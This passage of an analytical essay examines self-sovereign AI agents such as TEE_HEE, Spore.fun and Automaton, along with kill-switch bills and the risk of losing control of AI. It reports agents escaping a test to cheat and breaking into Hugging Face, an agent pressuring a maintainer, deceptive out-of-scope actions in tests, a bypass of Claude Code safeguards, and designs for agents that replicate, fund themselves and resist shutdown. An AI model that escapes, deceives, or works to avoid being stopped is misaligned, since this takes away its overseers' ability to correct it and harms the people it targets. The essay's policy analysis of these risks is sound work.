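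If the operator's account is true, this was neglect. They had stopped approving the agent's actions but could still abort it, and they didn't do so for six days after the post appeared. They resemble a boat owner who ties the kill cord to the boat because wearing it is a nuisance. MJ Rathbun damaged a stranger's reputation although its orders were to fix software, so a rule that covered only agents with malicious instructions would have missed it. The same rule would have covered ChaosGPT, which hurt nobody despite having the most destructive orders its maker could think of.

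Shambaugh also had no way to reach the person who could stop the agent until that person chose to come forward. The Truthdig essay *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* proposes that every agent should have a publicly named owner who can pause it and who answers for what it does. Its author, a specialist in neurological intensive care, worries about "responsibility laundering", in which people blame the agent for something they set in motion. The chance to shift blame might give some owners a reason to let their agents act without approval, since they could then truthfully say that they never saw the post, even though they had chosen not to look.

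### What has changed since 2023

The user on OpenAI's forum wasn't frightened of ChaosGPT, reasoning that its memory would probably vanish when the laptop was off and that it had no particular advantage at breaking into password-protected systems.

Switching off the computer still stops an agent that runs on it, but the agent no longer has to start from nothing after a restart. OpenClaw agents keep their instructions and memory in files, which they read each time they run. MJ Rathbun made its proposal, attack and apology during 59 hours of continuous activity.

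The second reason is out of date. DT Next's *Loss of control* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, roamed the internet unnoticed for days, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and nobody had released them on purpose or told them to attack Hugging Face.

Hours of activity are a poor measure of ability, because ChaosGPT could presumably have gone on searching and tweeting for as long as someone paid for it. The Hugging Face case is stronger evidence of ability, since the agents got past several obstacles without help and got into a real company's systems. It doesn't show how often an agent left alone for days would succeed.

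Scientific American reports that Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave seven models internet access and ran them 122 times in tests. In ten of those runs, the agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, such as sending malicious files to real people or leaving behind accounts that later agents could use. Seventeen of the 19 came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the average is a poor guide to how often agents in general do this. In one run, Mythos 5 used apparently deceptive tactics on a software maintainer, much as MJ Rathbun had pressured Shambaugh. The maintainer rejected its code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

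Agents still face other limits. They have now broken into systems and out of tests, but Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes both from a full escape, which he still considers hypothetical. An agent that uses a company's model also depends on that company, as ChaosGPT did on OpenAI.

That dependence may now be easier to reduce. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Each company could still have refused to serve the agent, but it would have had less evidence that it should, and the agent could have continued with the others. This weakened everyone else's veto without reducing the operator's own power.

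## Agents built so that no one holds the keys

MJ Rathbun's operator mostly left the agent alone but could have taken over at any time. Some builders have tried to give up that power over their own agents and to prove to strangers that they no longer have it. This is difficult to prove because a developer who has seen a password can promise never to use it but can't deliberately forget it, as the AI company Nous Research points out on its page about an agent called TEE_HEE.

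### A locked part of the processor

The builders' solution is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read or alter. On an ordinary computer, the administrator can inspect any program's memory, including any passwords in it. A trusted execution environment keeps out the administrator, the operating system and, on a rented machine, the cloud company.

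A program running there can generate a wallet key or a password that no person has ever seen. If it never sends the secret out, only the program can spend the money or log in to the account.

Outsiders can check the arrangement through remote attestation. The processor issues a signed certificate containing a hash, a short code calculated from the whole program that changes if anyone alters even one line. If the developer has published the program, anyone can calculate its hash and compare it with the one in the certificate. The signature can be traced to the chip's maker, such as Intel, so the developer can't simply write a false certificate.

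The certificate shows which program is running, but somebody still has to read that program to check that it doesn't pass the password to its developer. The chip maker also has to be honest and competent. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), an interview study of people who build such agents, acknowledges that "trustless" systems often just move the trust to code, hardware or some form of governance.

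The lock also doesn't keep the program running, because an administrator who can't read an agent's memory can still switch off the machine. Nous Research acknowledges this about its own system.

### TEE_HEE's week of independence

Members of Nous Research and of Teleport/Flashbots, a cryptocurrency group, built TEE_HEE to run an account on X. It posted every 30 minutes and had a wallet that could send and receive ether, Ethereum's currency.

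Locking up the wallet was easy, because whoever has the key controls the money. The X account was harder, because its previous owner could normally recover it through an email address, a phone number or a device that was still logged in. The program therefore had to take over the account and block those recovery methods before the processor issued a certificate naming it.

The program was designed to give its administrator the passwords seven days after launch, though its makers wrote that they had "set this pet rock free". *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) also describes this recovery window and says that no developer could act as the agent during the run. The makers could still stop the program during that time, because it ran on a single machine and they could "pull the power plug".

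For a week, the makers gave up approving the agent's posts, deleting them, and writing posts in its name. They could still abort the experiment at any time.

The proof was also incomplete. TEE_HEE's memory and control program ran inside the protected hardware, but its language model did not. The agent sent its requests to OpenRouter, which passes them on to models, and the makers said they were trusting OpenRouter to handle them faithfully. In principle, someone there could have written the replies without changing the certificate. The makers' page also has "TODO" in several places where the locations of the files for checking the claim should be, though it links to the code and the certificate's measurement at the end.

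### Breeding agents by token price

Spore.fun is an attempt to make agents compete, reproduce and die out. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) compares it to a "hunger games for AI agents" and identifies its developer as Marvin Tong of Phala Network, which supplies computers with trusted execution environments.

Each agent starts by issuing its own token, a digital asset that people can trade on the Solana blockchain, a public ledger kept by many independent computers. The agent promotes itself on social media and depends on trade in the token to survive. When the token's fully diluted valuation reaches 500,000, presumably in dollars, the agent can produce two offspring. Its token holders vote on what the offspring will be like and what they will do.

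A fully diluted valuation is the current price of a token multiplied by the maximum number that could ever exist. If that maximum is a billion and the latest buyer paid $0.0005 for one, the valuation is $500,000, even if people have spent only a few thousand dollars on the token. Agents on Spore.fun therefore reproduce when their token is popular, which doesn't necessarily mean they earn enough to cover their expenses.

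Accounts conflict on who can stop these agents. A developer told Hu and colleagues that his team had added a kill switch, which makes the server stop running an agent after its market value has fallen for two weeks. But Hu and Rong (2026) write in *Sovereign Agents* that even the original developers can't terminate an agent once it is running. Both statements could be true if the switch works automatically and the developers have no way to trigger it themselves. Even then, token holders could collectively shut down an agent by selling their tokens.

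This switch is a kind of dead man's switch controlled by investors, and it is fail-safe in the sense that the agent stops when they withdraw their support. But the token's price is a poor proxy for whether the agent should run. A harmful agent would continue if its token were rising, and a useful one could stop because its investors lost interest.

### Pay or stop

On 17 February 2026 Sigil Wen announced Automaton, describing it as "the first AI that earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human", CryptoRank reports. Anyone can download the program.

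Conway Research's *Automaton* page describes a program that, when started, creates an Ethereum wallet, prompts its creator for opening instructions, and then runs without approval for each step. When its credit gets low, it switches to a cheaper language model and drops tasks that can wait. If its credit falls further, it does as little as possible apart from looking for income. Under the page's rule, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing," the program stops when its credit reaches zero.

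An agent that does well can rent another virtual machine, put money in a new wallet and write instructions for a child agent. It can also edit its own code. Three fixed laws apply to it and all its descendants. The first forbids harming people, even if the agent must shut down as a result. Its creator has the right to inspect every change it makes.

Automaton's page doesn't mention a trusted execution environment. The program makes its own wallet key, but unless something else protects the key, whoever controls the computer can probably read it. Automaton aims for the most independence of the three projects, but it gives outsiders less proof of that independence than TEE_HEE did.

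### What the builders want

Hu and colleagues interviewed eight people with experience deploying self-sovereign agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each, and analysed eight recorded talks from a 2025 Ethereum conference. They recruited some participants through other participants, and one researcher did most of the sorting of answers into themes. The results are a good guide to how a small circle of enthusiasts thinks, but they can't show how common each view is.

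The main motive the researchers found was distrust of people. One participant said that buyers trust an agent's token more when the agent holds the keys, because no human can suddenly sell everything. Another said that the only way to assure depositors that nobody would hijack an agent holding their money was to run it in a trusted execution environment and prove each decision.

Nous Research had a similar worry about AI personalities on social media, which it called the "mechanical turk problem", after the chess-playing automaton with a man hidden inside. Its example was Truth Terminal, an AI account on X created by the artist Andy Ayrey, which received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Hu and colleagues describe Truth Terminal as managing its own account and wallet, but Nous Research wrote that people had to relay its posts or manage its passwords, and could have interfered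 without anyone noticing. This disagreement among specialists about who ran the best-known agent of this kind tends to support Nous Research's point.

Some builders want protection from seizure or censorship. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that an agent that can move between companies is a better long-term investment, because no single company can ruin it by suspending an account. Moloch Research, the group that has made the boldest claims about this, describes an agent called Navir that automatically restarts on other machines if one fails, so that "no single point of failure can bring him down" (quoted in P2P Foundation's *Sovereignty in Machine Intelligence*). Builders with this aim are trying to remove other people's vetoes, and may be happy to keep their own.

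Others treat the projects as experiments, or think that machines ought to be independent. Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami (2024), in *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain*, describe a forerunner they ran on a test network in 2022. They wanted artificial agents that live for themselves, "not as a tool for humans". Nous Research's page includes a passage about AIs as genuine subjects with a right to refuse requests, but it also calls the agent a pet rock, so it is hard to know how serious the passage is. ChainCatcher quotes Wen's prediction that machines will become employers and humans their contractors.

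Wen also has a commercial reason to want independent agents. Conway Research runs Conway Cloud, which rents computers and language models to agents that pay for their own operation. A page on the cryptocurrency exchange OKX describes Conway Cloud as the company's core product.

### A promise to partners

Like a dead hand, an agent with locked keys can be a commitment device, but it is meant to reassure partners rather than deter enemies. A locked wallet is supposed to convince depositors that nobody will steal their money.

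Suppose ten people each put $1,000 into a fund that an agent manages. If the developer has the key, he can take all $10,000, so sensible people may refuse to join. He gains customers by giving up that ability and letting the key exist only inside the protected hardware.

But the depositors don't need him to give up the power to stop the agent. He could keep an off switch that returned everyone's deposit, and they would be as safe from theft as before. Hu and colleagues write that a kill switch defeats the purpose of a trustless system because it leaves a human in central control. That seems too strong, because partners can share a veto. One of the study's participants described systems in which several people must use their keys together, or members must vote, before anyone can change or run an agent.

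A government with an automatic retaliation system would have trouble proving that the system is real. The agents also come closer to solving this problem. Schwartz and Horowitz thought a state was very unlikely to publish its code. The developer of a trading agent loses little by publishing the code, and attestation then shows that the machine is running it.

But a developer who can't steal from the agent may also be unable to repair it. The Spore.fun developer told Hu and colleagues that hostile users, without needing the agent's password, had flooded one agent's Twitter feed with messages about somebody else's token until it treated the token as its own. If the developer can't edit an agent's memory, a stranger who can send it messages may have more influence over it than the developer does. Another participant compared the risk to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database."

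### How independent the three agents are

Besides locked keys, Qu and colleagues require a self-sovereign agent to work without human supervision, get and spend the money it needs to keep running, survive the loss of any one host, and adapt when conditions change. They describe four levels, starting with an ordinary agent whose owner pays the bills. A Level 2 agent covers its own costs, a Level 3 agent also copies itself elsewhere to survive, and a Level 4 agent can also rewrite its methods or code to cope with changing conditions.

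Hu and Rong distinguish an agent's autonomy, or how far it runs without direction, from its sovereignty, which concerns them more. They call an agent sovereign if, in practice, no one can terminate it alone. A very simple program can therefore be sovereign if it runs where nobody can remove it, even though a highly capable agent on a company's server is not.

The table applies both tests, relying mostly on the projects' own descriptions. The last row is Hu and Rong's test, and the other rows are Qu and colleagues'.

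| Test | TEE_HEE | Spore.fun | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works unsupervised | Yes, at posting | Yes, though token holders vote on offspring | Yes, by design |
| Pays its own way | It has a wallet, but its makers describe no income | Perhaps, while people buy its token | By design, but unproven |
| Survives losing a host | No | Partly, through its offspring | Partly, but its offspring use the same cloud |
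| Adapts | Its makers describe no way for it to do so | Mainly from one generation to the next | Yes, by editing its own code |
| Nobody can end it alone | No | Disputed | No, if Conway Cloud can refuse service |

On Qu and colleagues' scale, TEE_HEE is a Level 1 agent with unusually strong security. A Spore.fun agent with a popular token may reach Level 2. Automaton's design includes the features of Level 4, but each level builds on the ones below it, and nobody has shown that Automaton reliably earns enough to cover its costs. Qu and colleagues judged Spore.fun and similar projects economically limited because most earn money only by selling joke tokens.

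### Claimed earnings

An agent breaks even, in Qu and colleagues' formula, when

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry.

The left side is its expected revenue over some period. The right side adds up the costs of running the language model, using outside tools, renting computers, making transactions and repeating failed attempts.

They report that, according to one model maker, running an agent continuously costs about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. They also cite a man who wrote on LinkedIn that his agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At a dollar an hour, running the agent would have left $32 for other expenses. That would be a narrow success, but the evidence is one man's account of one week, and another 2,000 posts might not earn as much.

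The evidence about Automaton's earnings is no better. Wen had announced that the agent already covered its own costs, but TBPN Digest (2026) describes this as its goal. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* notes that nobody has verified whether Conway Cloud works at a meaningful scale. Tiphis published *Surviving as an AI Agent*, a first-person account by an agent that had supposedly spent more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud, paying for its own computing, but nobody has confirmed this either.

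Anyone can check some of this on a public blockchain, which shows money arriving in a wallet but not why somebody sent it. Automaton comes with a command that lets its creator add funds, so an agent could look self-supporting while its owner was topping it up.

The largest figures reflect speculation. Hu and colleagues cite a total market value of $10 billion for all such agents in December 2024, and a peak of $1 billion for a single token launched by Truth Terminal's fans. These values are token prices multiplied by the number of tokens, and the agents could not have spent those sums. According to MEXC, another cryptocurrency exchange, traders also speculated on a token advertised as passing some of its transaction fees to Wen.

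### What each agent still needed

Hu and Rong argue that agents like those on Spore.fun are difficult to govern because they involve six layers of technology. These are the physical cables and data centres, the internet's protocols, a blockchain, a network of computers with many owners, the trusted execution environment (protected hardware), and the agent itself. The cable company isn't responsible for what people send over its cables, the computer's owner can't see what is running inside the protected hardware, and the agent isn't a legal person, so no one can sue it. They argue that both responsibility and the power to intervene disappear as one moves from layer to layer.

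They are right about responsibility, but their argument about intervention is weaker. A computer's owner doesn't have to read a program to switch it off. A better argument is that the hardware hides the program, so the owner may not know which one to switch off, and a court or a victim would first have to identify the right machine. If the agent posts on X every half hour, it is easier to intervene through X.

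| Dependence | TEE_HEE | Spore.fun | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Intel, whose signature supports the proof | The maker of the protected chips in Phala's network | No special chip mentioned |
| Host | One machine that the makers could unplug | Phala's network | Conway Cloud |
| Model supplier | OpenRouter and the companies behind it | Probably an outside company | Conway's service, which offers models from several other companies |
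| Platform | X and an email provider | X for publicity and Pump.fun for launching its token | Wherever it sells its work |
| Money | Probably its makers | Buyers of its token | Customers or its creator |

Hu and Rong measure an agent's "infrastructural hardness", meaning how well the technology under it resists intervention or collapse. But an agent usually needs every part of that technology at once, so a very secure wallet doesn't help much if the model company closes the agent's account. If an agent relied on five suppliers, and each had an independent 10% chance of dropping it in a given year, it would have only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of keeping all five. One participant in *Trustless Autonomy* said most agents today collapse when somebody cuts off their data feeds or access to a model.

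Makers can remove some of these dependencies. They can use a downloaded model instead of a company's, and newer graphics chips can run one inside a trusted execution environment. Agents can also copy themselves, and Qu and colleagues say that a family of agents becomes persistent when it starts new copies faster than others shut them down. A family of ten that starts three copies a day will grow if it loses two a day, but will be gone in five days if it loses five a day. If all the copies use the same model supplier, though, a single ban could stop every one of them.

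Developers may also have a financial reason to keep some control. Qu and colleagues expect developers to prefer, at first, agents that share a wallet with them or pay them a kind of tax, because fully independent copies would earn them nothing. With a shared wallet, the developer can restrain the agents by withdrawing the funds.

### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, replied to Wen's announcement on 19 February 2026 with "Bro, this is wrong." His post, quoted by ForkLog, said that "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs", which means letting agents run longer without anyone correcting them, was not good for the world. He wrote that this currently produces "slop" that solves nobody's problems. He thought the same approach would maximise the risk of irreversible harm once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous.

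He also thought the project misunderstood Ethereum, which he had helped create to free people. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* reports that he also questioned how sovereign such agents are when they depend on models from a few large companies. This is slightly at odds with his main objection, because those companies are among those who could still stop a dangerous agent.

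Neither EtherWorld nor Bankless reports a reply from Wen. Bankless reports a defence by Nader Dabit, a software developer and executive, who said that progress in cryptocurrency has mostly come from people who built strange things before anyone understood why they mattered. That is a fair argument for allowing experiments, but it doesn't answer Buterin's concern about what happens once the agents are dangerous.

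Conway Research suggests a better answer on its page. It says an agent can survive only through "honest work that others voluntarily pay for", so customers constantly give it feedback, and an agent that is no use to anyone runs out of money. But only customers can give this feedback. Scott Shambaugh, the programmer whom MJ Rathbun attacked, was not a customer and could not have stopped the agent by withholding money. Fraud can also pay well, and Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue may end up committing it even if its maker never intended it to.

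Automaton's first law forbids fraud, and under the page's instructions, the agent must "accept death rather than violate" it. According to the same page, selection pressure will decide which families of agents survive. If two agents have the same laws but one interprets them more loosely and earns more, that agent can afford more offspring and write their opening instructions. Anyone can also copy the published program and delete the laws. COAI Research's *Position* describes another danger, in which agents like these gradually take over economic roles until people have little influence left, without any agent having to break a law.

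## What deliberate release means for the risk of losing control of AI

Most warnings about losing control of AI describe an accident, in which training gives a model a goal its makers never wanted, and they notice too late. Someone who releases an agent on purpose can write the goal into its instructions. The makers of ChaosGPT, TEE_HEE and Automaton were joking, experimenting or building a business, and other people could probably still have stopped their agents. Someone more determined might try harder to keep an agent from being stopped.

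Loss of control usually means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people can't regain it, or can do so only through great sacrifice. The definition doesn't specify a cause, so a deliberate release can count. It doesn't count while the person who started the agent can still close the program or the company that rents it a computer can switch the machine off. But an agent that still follows orders from someone who gave up the keys years ago would count, even though it is doing what that person once wanted, because nobody can change the orders any more.

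Loss of control can also be defined by intention. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, describes a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which a system pursues, outside testing, a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. If an operator orders an agent to survive by any means and it does, the operator intended the goal, so on the most natural reading this isn't loss of control. The bill lists other incidents that would allow the government to act, and some of these, such as interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down, don't depend on anyone's intentions.

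According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, said that people could lose control of an AI system if three things were true at once: its goal is misaligned, it is able to pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. An agent that someone released on purpose might be well aligned with that person but badly misaligned with everyone else. The condition of a misaligned goal could therefore be met even if companies learned to train models that never develop unwanted goals of their own.

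The argument that deliberate release could lead to loss of control has four premises:

1. Someone who is able to release such an agent will want to.
2. That person will have a capable enough model.
3. The agent will be able to keep running.
4. Nobody else will be able to stop it.

All four have to be true of the same release.

### People who say they will do it

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in Hyperdimensional, reported in 2026 that he had met people who told him they intended to release swarms of self-sovereign agents. He said that some of these people were quite well-resourced, and that their motives were performance art or a fanatical belief that mere computation can't be unsafe.

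This is one writer's account of conversations with people he doesn't name or count, and people often announce plans they never carry out. The story also supports Ball's larger claim that such agents are inevitable. But the story is easy to believe, because ChaosGPT's maker had already given an agent destructive orders for show, and anyone can download Automaton.

Other motives are more ordinary. Qu and colleagues suggest that someone might release a self-sovereign agent to make money, or as an open-ended experiment like the early days of Bitcoin. An article in Just Security argues that states and other attackers have strong incentives to build highly autonomous agents for hacking. A spy agency would normally want to be able to call off its agent, but it might accept less control than a company would because investigators can trace messages between the agency and the agent.

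Even if nearly everyone refrains, one release may be enough. Suppose that 1,000 people or groups could release such an agent, and that each has a 0.2% chance of doing so, independently of the others. These numbers are invented. Each actor has a 99.8% chance of refraining, so the chance that all 1,000 refrain is 0.998 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 14%. The chance of at least one release is therefore

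1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86.

| Able actors | Chance that each releases an agent | Chance of at least one release |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Almost certain |

As models become cheaper and better, more actors will probably be able to release an AI agent built to be unstoppable, so the risk of losing control could grow even if people become no more reckless.

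This result depends on the assumption that actors decide independently. There might instead be an even chance that nobody releases agents and an even chance that releasing them becomes a fashion, in which case each actor has a 0.4% chance of doing it. The average chance per actor is still 0.2%, but the chance of at least one release falls to about 49%. If releasing agents did become a fashion, there would probably be several releases.

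A release also isn't the same as a loss of control. Let s be the chance that a given release meets the other three premises. The chance that at least one release does so is then

1 − (1 − 0.002s)¹⁰⁰⁰.

If s is 1%, this comes to about 2%, and if s is 10%, about 18%. So someone can accept the first premise completely and still think the overall danger is small if they believe released agents nearly always fail.

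People who release a harmful agent don't have to be malicious. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described how well-meaning people can cause such harm in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several people can each take an action alone, and each relies on an honest estimate of whether it would do good, the most optimistic person decides for everybody. If releasing an agent would be harmful, but one well-meaning person in 500 thinks it would do good, a group of 1,000 will contain about two people who would release it.

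The three philosophers proposed that people in this position should give weight to the fact that the others have held back, instead of relying only on their own judgment. This might persuade a thoughtful builder to wait, but it is unlikely to persuade the people Ball met who are certain that computation can't hurt anyone.

### A model that nobody can take back

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so that anyone can download and run it. These open-weight models generally lag behind the best closed models, which companies offer only through their own services. The lag delays someone planning a deliberate release but doesn't necessarily stop them. If a closed model first becomes able to survive unaided in January, and open models are nine months behind, that person can download a model with the same ability in October.

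The delay is useful if other people prepare during it. Cloud companies and banks could test the closed model to learn what to look for. By October, defenders would also have better models than the one the releaser had just obtained. But the releaser only needs an agent that can avoid being shut down, which may not require the best model.

Open weights also weaken the developer's safeguards, because the company can't watch for misuse or cut off users when the model runs on somebody else's computer. The model's training may still lead it to refuse harmful orders, but a person with the weights can train it further to remove those refusals, and can take as long as they like.

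OpenAI's tests suggest that an AI agent's behaviour depends heavily on the set-up around the model. The company had turned off its usual protections during the July 2026 tests in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. ITWeb reports that OpenAI later found its models were over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions it uses for real customers. But someone who deliberately releases an agent writes their own software and instructions, so they can leave out whatever produced the improvement.

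A releaser might also use a closed model without the company that runs it noticing. In November 2025 Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had bypassed the safeguards on Claude Code, its programming agent, and used it against roughly thirty targets. The agent carried out 80 to 90% of the operation, according to Just Security. But using Anthropic's product exposed the group to discovery. A spy might accept that risk for a short operation, whereas an agent meant to run for years would have to go unnoticed the whole time.

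Governments could limit future open-weight releases. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reported in late 2026 that China had announced draft export controls. CNAS thought these might signal a move away from open-weight models, which China had long favoured. Such restrictions can't remove copies people already have, so at best they would limit people who deliberately release agents to models about as capable as current ones. How dangerous those agents would be depends on whether they could keep themselves running without human help.

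### What OpenAI could still switch off

The July incident is the best evidence of what agents can do without permission, and it also shows what they still lacked. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep separate. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. The agents found that they could exchange messages through an internal store of software packages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face.

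Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. According to ITWeb, they then turned back to OpenAI's systems and continued there until 19 July, when OpenAI's monitoring flagged them and the company began to shut them down. They had also run code on Hugging Face's servers and on another platform, but they earned nothing, held no money and bought no computing power.

Hugging Face could keep the agents out of its own systems, but it couldn't stop them from running. OpenAI could, because the model weights stayed on its machines. As Ball points out, someone could have found those machines and unplugged them if everything else had failed. An agent released on purpose might encounter many companies that can block it from their own systems but none that can shut it down.

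Ben Hayum of CNAS makes a similar distinction in a 2026 report, which Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control* summarises. He calls the agents in that summer's incidents "persistent" and reserves "sovereign" for agents that could obtain computing power, copy themselves across networks and resist being shut down. An agent might become sovereign because someone orders it to survive, because its task is so long or difficult that it never finishes, or because it concludes that staying in operation is the best way to complete its task. Only the first requires anyone to want a sovereign agent. The second could result from carelessness, since a user who sets an endless task may not realise that it could make the agent sovereign.

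Hayum's report notes that agents were still limited when Conway, the platform behind Automaton, opened in February 2026, but have improved considerably since. He argues that if sovereign agents managed to build resilient, decentralised and untraceable infrastructure, there would be no way left to stop them. That condition is hard to meet, since an agent might be good at hacking and still leave a trail of bills and login records.

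After the tests in which models copied themselves, security experts doubted that the largest models could do so unnoticed. This objection applies less to deliberate release, because an agent doesn't have to escape unnoticed if its owner has already used ordinary accounts to put copies in several places. Tests of escape may therefore underestimate how well a released agent would do at first. They are more relevant later, when the first accounts have closed and the agent has to find new ones without help.

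ITWeb argues that someone could buy or arrange income, a wallet, computing and copies today, so a misbehaving agent is only a few purchases away from being one that no single party can switch off. Wallets and computers are easy to buy, but it is much less clear that someone could arrange the income. There is still little public evidence that agents can earn a reliable income, and a releaser can't buy an agent that is good at business if nobody has built one.

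### The cost of staying alive

Ball thinks the only limit on self-replication built into AI itself is the cost of computing. Most software costs almost nothing to copy and run, but a large language model needs expensive chips and electricity for as long as it runs.

One agent costs about a dollar an hour to run, according to Qu and colleagues, which comes to $8,760 a year. A wealthy person who released an agent could give it the money in advance. A gift of $100,000 would keep one agent running for more than eleven years, or a hundred agents for about six weeks. An agent funded this way could do harm until the money ran out, even if it earned no income.

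To multiply without more gifts, an agent has to earn more than it spends. Suppose it spends $1 an hour and gives each new copy $168, enough to run for a week. If it earns $1.20 an hour, it can save that sum in five weeks. If competition from other agents pushes its earnings down to $1.05 an hour, it needs twenty weeks, and at $1 it can never afford a copy.

Ball expects this kind of competition in online piecework, where he thinks agents would earn barely enough to survive. He therefore expects many to turn to crime, such as theft, or blackmail using secrets an agent could find in huge amounts of personal data. Crime might let a family of agents grow quickly, but its victims complain to the police and to their banks. An agent can also steal computing instead of buying it, as the July agents did on a small scale, but the computers' owners have good reason to look for the intruder.

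Ball is very unsure how many self-sovereign agents there will be, and says that working independently might not be very profitable. On present evidence, a few well-funded agents lasting a year seems much more plausible than a population of them growing on its own earnings.

### Kill switches and who holds them

The fourth premise is true only if every company and government that might stop the agent fails to do so. Lawmakers and companies have proposed several measures, but many of these depend on whoever runs an agent being willing to stop it, and someone who releases one deliberately may want it to keep running.

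| Measure | Who would stop the agent | Does it reach an unwilling releaser? |
|---|---|---|
| House bill on kill switches | A large AI company, if necessary on government orders | Only if the agent uses that company's service |
| Senate bill on emergency buttons | The company that sells the model | Probably only in the same case |
| Companies' own shutdown procedures | The company running the model | Only on the company's own systems |
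| Licences for AI chips | Whoever issues the licences | Yes, if the agent's chips need one |
| Duties on computing and payment companies | A cloud company, bank or exchange | Yes, if the agent needs a company that complies |
| Agent identities | Every service that checks them | Partly, if services refuse agents without one |
| Liability for releasers | A court, but only indirectly | It reaches the person but may not stop the agent |

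The House bill, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop their models, cut off particular users and shut a system down. After certain incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If it disobeyed, it could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the government would get no universal switch and no direct access to the companies' servers.

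The text covers only systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing, and only companies that offer such a system to others and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It exempts anyone who operates such a system purely for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes, which would include a hobbyist like ChaosGPT's maker and probably the performance artists whom Ball met. Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year, taking into account how developers release their weights, but the House bill doesn't let it remove that exemption.

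The bill could still affect someone who releases an agent that relies on one of these companies. The company would have to be able to suspend any user or pattern of use that it or the government identified as a risk. But shutting down the developer's servers would not affect an agent running on downloaded weights.

Lieu has argued that Congress should act quickly because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). His bill suits that problem well because, in the July incident, a company had the power to stop the agents and did not want them to continue.

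In September Senator John Kennedy proposed an AI Emergency Button Act. By his description, anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to give it a kill switch, and the company would decide when to use it. This seems to leave out a person who releases an agent without selling anything. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to fast-track the bill, but Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software that analyses prescriptions. He may be right that the bill would burden harmless products, and it could also miss the agents that are hardest to stop.

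Neither bill has become law. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed the House bill as in committee in late August, and IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* described both as proposals in the autumn. If the bills haven't passed when a new Congress begins in January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Some companies are improving their procedures without waiting for a law. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes OpenAI's new system, in which a program monitors the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. Staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible default, because the agent stops if people can't work out what is happening.

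OpenAI wants shutdown for severe problems to eventually be fully automatic. Like a dead hand, that system would act without anyone's approval, but a false trigger would usually lose some work rather than start a war. The harm could be greater if hospitals or power companies relied on the model, which IT Brew mentions as one of the difficulties with kill switches.

Automatic shutdown also depends on detecting the problem. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, and found that it didn't catch half of the attacks in any of the ten runs. Better monitoring would make accidents at these companies less dangerous, but it would do little about an agent running on a stranger's computer.

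### Controls that don't need the releaser's help

Some measures would target the resources an agent needs instead of its owner. In 2024 CNAS proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence, Axios reports. A chip would stop when its licence ran out, whatever the agent's owner wanted and even if nobody knew who the owner was.

Existing versions of this technology would need to be made harder to get around, and CNAS says countries would have to coordinate so that all the most advanced chips had it. Chips already in use without it would presumably keep working. Each licence also applies to a chip, and an agent that rents time on a licensed chip looks much like any other customer, so the authorities would have to find the right chip or cut off many innocent users.

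Hayum's recommendations include stronger identity checks, cybersecurity and payment systems, since an agent has to deal with all three. These measures could be effective because they don't require the releaser's consent. Nobody can switch off a cryptocurrency wallet on the blockchain itself, as ITWeb points out, but companies that sell computing power can still refuse the agent's money.

A single identity check may not achieve much, though. A performance artist might show a passport, rent a computer, and hand the account to the agent. The check would identify someone to blame but wouldn't stop the agent. Requiring the cloud company to ask from time to time whether a responsible person was still there, and to suspend the account if nobody answered, would help more. Railways did something similar when they added a buzzer to the dead man's pedal.

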